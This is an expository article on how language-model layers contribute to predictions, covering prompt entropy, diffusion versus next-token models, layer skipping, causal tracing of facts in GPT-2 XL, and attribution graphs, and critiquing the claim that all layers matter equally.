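Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared BERT with two models trained on next-token prediction, Pythia-410M and Mamba 370M. One of their measures, prompt entropy, shows how widely the hidden states of a single text spread out:

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the hidden states' total squared length that lies along direction i. If four directions have equal shares, S is 1.39. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, S is 0.17, and the hidden states are much more compressed.

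Entropy dips sharply in Pythia's middle layers, stays high throughout BERT, and is fairly flat across Mamba's layers. Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the ones before it. They found a similar dip in AIM, an image model that predicts the next patch, but not in four image models trained in other ways.

Mamba counts against this explanation because it was also trained on next-token prediction but has no comparable dip. Normalization could partly explain the contrast with BERT. Skean and colleagues trace Pythia's dip to the points where a layer's output joins the residual stream, and BERT normalizes the stream at those points while Pythia does not. A few tokens with very long hidden-state vectors could also lower the entropy by dominating the total.

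Compression is separate from equal contribution. Larger versions of both Pythia and Mamba follow He and Su's law, so PR can apparently fall evenly across the layers whether or not the middle ones compress the text.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models generate text using a variant of masked language modeling. Training hides a varying share of the tokens, up to all of them. To write an answer, the model starts with blanks and fills them in over many steps.

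*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compares three models of similar size. LLaDA was trained on diffusion from the start, and Qwen2.5 was trained on next-token prediction. Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights and was then trained on diffusion.

In LLaDA, the first 13 or so layers barely change the direction of the hidden state, with cosine similarities above 0.95 between neighbouring layers. The largest changes in direction occur near the final layer. Qwen2.5 has no similar run of layers that barely change the direction, and Dream closely resembles Qwen2.5.

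The researchers then skipped the layers that changed the hidden state's direction least, never choosing two in a row. The table gives accuracy on the maths problems in GSM8K for the instruction-tuned versions.

| Layers skipped | LLaDA (32 layers) | Qwen2.5 (28 layers) | Dream (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 62% | 80% |
| 2 | 75% | 51% | 73% |
| 4 | 74% | 26% | 14% |
| 6 | 74% | 4% | 3% |

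Most of the layers skipped in LLaDA were in the first 40–60% of the network. Its early layers therefore seem less necessary than those of the next-token models, at least for these tasks.

Goel and colleagues conclude that diffusion training causes the redundancy and that Dream retains the pattern from its original training. Dream shows that diffusion training doesn't always produce LLaDA's pattern. But Dream inherited both its architecture and its starting weights from Qwen2.5, so either could explain the resemblance between them. LLaDA is the only model in the comparison trained on diffusion from scratch, and it also differs from Qwen2.5 in architecture and data, so those differences could explain its redundancy.

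The way the models generate text may also matter. LLaDA can revise its prediction for a blank at each step until it fills the blank, whereas Qwen2.5 chooses each token after one pass, which could make it more sensitive to a missing layer. Goel and colleagues didn't measure PR or the loss at each layer, so the law of equi-learning remains untested in these models.

### A controlled test

Testing whether the task matters requires models that differ only in their training task. Weller and colleagues' Ettin suite contains six pairs of such models, with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Both models in a pair have the same size, layers and training data, but one predicts the next token and the other predicts masked tokens. Researchers could measure PR in these pairs without training new models. Ideally, they would also use a measure that doesn't depend on token numbering, and score both models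 on the same held-out text.

The Ettin pairs still differ in attention as well as task, since only the masked models can look at later tokens. Researchers could separate the two by adding a model that predicts the next token with full attention over the text so far, as *ENTP* (2024) proposes, and one that predicts masked tokens from earlier tokens only. If the even pattern depended on the task under both kinds of attention, He and Su's explanation would be much stronger.

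The comparison should also cover all of training, because the law appears only after enough training. In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) trained one small model of each kind for 20,000 steps on children's stories. The next-token model performed best at step 14,000, while the diffusion model was still improving at the end. The diffusion model also had 32% more parameters, and each model was trained only once, so the difference may not be due to the task alone. Ettin's 236 saved checkpoints per model would let researchers compare the pairs throughout training.

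Multi-token prediction would be a useful addition. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) describes a version in which extra output modules predict tokens further ahead, and training adds their losses to the usual one. The added losses encourage the main stack to retain information that predicting the next token alone doesn't require, which could change how PR falls across the layers.

None of these comparisons would show whether an even pattern makes a model better. To test that, researchers would have to change how progress is distributed across layers while keeping the task the same, then compare the final losses. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) comes close to this by comparing Llama 3.2 1B with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to predict the next token from early layers too. A learned linear map read predictions from each layer of both models.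 The fine-tuned version was more accurate at every intermediate layer, by up to 22 percentage points, but the original was as good or better at the last layer.

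## What layer-wise measurements support in interpreting a model

He and Su infer from the law of equi-learning that people who explain a model's predictions should consider all its layers together. Their argument can be set out in steps:

1. Each layer lowers PR by about the same factor.
2. PR tracks how well a layer's hidden states predict the next token.
3. Layers that improve prediction equally are equally important in forming the features behind it.
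4. An explanation of a prediction should therefore draw on all layers and not single out a few.

The first two premises hold only roughly, because steps can be quite uneven even when correlations are near −1, and PR depends on how the tokenizer numbers its vocabulary. Even if both were exactly true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Premise 3 is an inference from how much a layer improves predictions to what the layer does, and the size of the improvement doesn't always indicate what the layer does.

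### Equal gains and different jobs

In the invented ten-layer model from earlier, each layer settles a different 100 of 1,000 tokens and lowers the average loss by 0.4. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 tokens are answers to factual questions, and layer 4 settles all 20. The average loss still falls by the same amount at each layer, but anyone explaining one of those answers should concentrate on layer 4. The law describes an average over thousands of tokens, so it doesn't show which layer matters most for a single prediction, which is usually what an explanation is about.

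A layer can also be essential without lowering PR. In the earlier example where the next word depends on whether two numbers match, only the layer that multiplies the numbers would lower PR, even though it needs the layers that wrote them.

He and Su cite two works as crediting particular layers too much. One of them, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), found that different kinds of linguistic information typically become available in order across BERT's layers, with parts of speech early and the reference of pronouns late. BERT is an awkward example for He and Su, since they found only a noisy version of the law in it. Even a perfect fit to the law wouldn't contradict Tenney and colleagues, who were describing which kind of work happens in which layers.

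### Tracing a fact through the layers

Some of the best-known evidence for specialized layers comes from causal tracing, the method behind Liu and colleagues' Space Needle test. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran a model three times on each prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

- In the clean run, they let the model work normally and saved every hidden state.
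- In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
- In the restored run, they added the same noise but put back one saved hidden state, at one layer and one token position, and let the later layers continue from there.

They then compared the probability of the correct answer in the three runs:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

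indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one hidden state raised the probability to 0.301, that state's indirect effect would be 0.3.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, after layer 15 at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring only feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring states near the top of the network at the prompt's last token also had large effects, as expected just before the prediction.

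The restored state at layer 15 contains everything the first 15 layers wrote at that position, and the layers above then process it as usual. The peak at layer 15 therefore doesn't mean that layer 15 retrieves the fact.

Meng and colleagues froze the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token at their corrupted values, so that restoring a state could no longer change them. Restoring a state from the lowest layers then stopped helping, but restoring one from a higher layer still worked. The lower states must therefore have helped because feed-forward modules in later layers processed them. Freezing attention instead did not produce this contrast. The contrast under frozen feed-forward outputs is better evidence for a local function than the peak is.

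"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that the feed-forward parts of middle layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token. The paper tests this by editing the feed-forward weights of one middle layer to insert new facts. On 10,000 facts, the model gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time after editing and 22.2% before. But ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model originally stored the fact there.

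*Does Localization Inform Editing?* reports that the layers identified by causal tracing can differ from those where editing works best. It also notes that researchers usually restore the outputs of several adjacent layers at once, such as five or ten. A peak in a causal tracing plot therefore marks a range of layers rather than a single layer.

### Groups with different functions

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store a given fact equally well. On this view, the middle layers have a special function as a group, but no single one of them does.

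This is close to the suggestion by Liu and colleagues that layers form groups with different functions and average out errors within each group.

Liu and colleagues ran causal tracing on six Pythia models with 6 to 36 layers, but only the largest, Pythia 12B, gave a usable result. The others gave "Seattle" a negligible probability even without noise. In an earlier group of Pythia 12B's layers, restoring the state at any of the subject's three tokens recovered much of the probability of "Seattle". In a later group, only the state at "downtown" mattered. Liu and colleagues compared this with published traces of models with 28, 44 and 48 layers and found that each group takes up roughly the same share of the network's depth. This fits the idea that deeper models have larger groups rather than more groups.

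If they are right, He and Su's advice works within a group of layers but not between groups. Suppose 12 layers each retrieve the landmark's city, but noisily. The layer with the highest score on one prompt may have scored highest by chance, so naming it as the place where the model stores the fact would be misleading. But attributing the prediction to the whole network would hide the difference between the layers that retrieve facts about the landmark and those that select the city.

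The evidence that layers within a group are redundant is still limited, as it comes from one prompt and one draw of the noise. Liu and colleagues argue that if a single layer retrieved the fact, restoring any state after that layer should work equally well, but they found that recovery varied from layer to layer. This variation could also arise because the restored state is combined with states at other positions that are still corrupted, and the harm from that mismatch may differ between layers.

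Skipping one layer of the group, then several, then all of them would be a sharper test. If the layers average their errors, the damage should grow gradually, but if one layer is essential, the damage should appear as soon as that layer is skipped. There is some support from model editing. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) used causal tracing to choose a range of feed-forward layers to edit in GPT-J, and Liu and colleagues note that editing a group this way works better than editing a single layer.

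### A band of layers in a large model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports specialized layers in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It numbers layers from 0 to 100, so that layer 38 is 38% of the way up. Read with the Jacobian lens, the layers fall into three regions:

| Region | Approximate depth | What the lens finds |
|---|---|---|
| "Sensory" | Below 38% | Almost nothing interpretable |
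| "Workspace" | 38–92% | Abstract concepts that persist across neighbouring tokens |
| "Motor" | Above 92% | The token the model is about to produce |

The numbers given for the boundaries are approximate. The study sampled only 25 layers, which makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and some models change more gradually. The lens may also miss meaningful content in the early layers.

To check the lower boundary without the lens, the researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the blend. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

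They also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position over a band of layers. The heaviest version reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning questions to nearly zero but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. It also disturbed most next-token predictions in ordinary text much less than the reasoning questions. Content in these layers can therefore be vital to some answers but make little difference to an average over ordinary text, the kind used in PR and loss curves.

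### Other tasks have other best layers

A hidden state that is better for predicting the next token can be worse for other tasks. Developers often use a model's hidden states as embeddings of whole texts, for example to sort documents by topic. Skean and colleagues tested every layer's embeddings on 32 such tasks, using Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba, BERT and versions of Llama 3 adapted for embedding. On nearly every task, an intermediate layer did better than the last. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

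How often an intermediate layer scores best is weak evidence by itself. If a model had 24 equally good layers whose scores differed only by luck, one of the 23 intermediate layers would score best 96% of the time. The size of the improvement over the final layer and the tendency of the best layers to be near the middle are stronger evidence.

Other studies also find that the last layer isn't reliably best, but they disagree about which layer is. *Pooling And Attention* (2024) found that other layers beat the last on embedding tasks in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), scores on most types of task rose from the early to the middle layers, fell, and then recovered near the top. The peak was usually in the last few layers, though not always the very last.

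Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialized to the training task. Their results on five image models are consistent with this. Classification accuracy peaked in the middle layers of AIM, the only one trained to predict the next patch, but rose until the last layer in the other four.

He and Su's claim that a model has half its capability at the midpoint therefore applies at most to next-token prediction. For sorting documents, the middle layer may work best, and the layers above it may make the results worse. Someone choosing a layer for an embedding should test several on the task itself.

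### Methods that cover every layer

Attribution graphs come close to the kind of method He and Su call for. Anthropic researchers introduced them in 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*, using an 18-layer language model. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward parts with features, which are units that are usually inactive and are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

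m̂ₗ = D₁→ₗ f₁ + D₂→ₗ f₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ fₗ

Here m̂ₗ is the imitation of layer l's feed-forward output, fₖ lists the activations of the features that take their input at layer k, and the matrix Dₖ→ₗ turns those activations into their contribution at layer l.

The researchers then fix the attention patterns and normalization scales at their values for one prompt. *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the method, explains that this makes the features' effects on one another linear, so they can be added. If a "Space Needle" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 towards "Seattle", it contributes 1.2 to that token's score. A "downtown" feature with an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.3 contributes another 0.3.

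The graph shows these direct effects among input tokens, features and possible next tokens. It also includes error nodes, which represent what the transcoder fails to reproduce. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the page for a software library, describes how researchers can then check a graph by changing a feature's activation and observing the model's output.

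These graphs meet He and Su's call in one respect, because they can include features from any layer. But the method doesn't assume that layers matter equally. It assigns credit separately for each prompt, and a few layers may receive most of the credit. Examining all layers before deciding that only a few matter makes sense even if premise 3 is false.

Cross-layer features also suit groups of similar layers. If a dozen layers strengthen the same feature, the transcoder can represent their combined effect with one feature instead of a chain of near-copies. But the graph places that feature at the layer where the transcoder reads it, and the original model may compute much of it in other layers.

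The graphs are also incomplete. Knowledge Atlas' summary *Circuit Tracing* reports that even the largest transcoder matched the original model's top token on only 50% of prompts. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs also don't explain why attention focused on certain tokens. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by explaining those patterns in terms of features. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), published when the software was released, describes the graphs as revealing only some of the steps behind an output.

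### Finding where a model settles an answer

Suppose an analyst wants to find the layer at which a 48-layer model settles on "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in downtown". She first has to define "settles", because each definition requires a different measurement. The results below are invented.

| Her question | Measurement | Result | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| When can the answer be read? | Tuned lens | "Seattle" ranks first from layer 29 onwards | The hidden state at layer 29 is enough for this lens to predict the answer |
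| Where is the information the answer depends on? | Causal tracing | Restoring the state at "Needle" works up to layer 22, and at "downtown" from layer 26 | The information reaches the last position at around layers 22–26 |
| Which layers does the answer need? | Skipping layers singly and together | Skipping any one of layers 12–20 has little effect, but skipping all nine removes the answer | The model needs some of these layers, but no particular one |
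| Which concepts lead to the answer? | Attribution graph, then an intervention | Switching off a "Space Needle" feature removes the answer | The feature helps cause this answer |
| How does prediction improve on average? | PR over many texts | Log PR falls evenly | Gains in predicting token indices are spread over the layers, but this doesn't locate "Seattle" |

These results involve different layers but are compatible, because the model could retrieve the city in layers 12–20, move it to the last position a few layers later, and by layer 29 convert it to a form the lens can decode.

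She should be careful about treating layer 29 as the point where the prediction is determined. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that when a model computes unstated intermediate steps, the tuned lens tends to show the final output instead of those steps. The lens might therefore show "Seattle" before the model has finished computing it. She should also check the result of skipping the nine layers by replacing each layer's output with its average instead of deleting it.

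If by "settled" she means that the landmark's name can no longer change the answer, she can test that directly. She could run the same sentence with the Eiffel Tower and save its hidden states. Then, in the Space Needle sentence, she would replace the states at the landmark's tokens with the saved ones from a chosen layer upwards. If the answer changes to "Paris" when she starts at layer 20 but stays "Seattle" when she starts at layer 27, the information from the landmark's name that determines the answer must have reached the last position between those layers.

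All of this would apply to only one sentence. To make a claim about landmarks in general, she would have to repeat the test on many of them and report the spread as well as the average. If half the answers settled near layer 15 and the other half near layer 40, the average would be about layer 27, where none of them settled.
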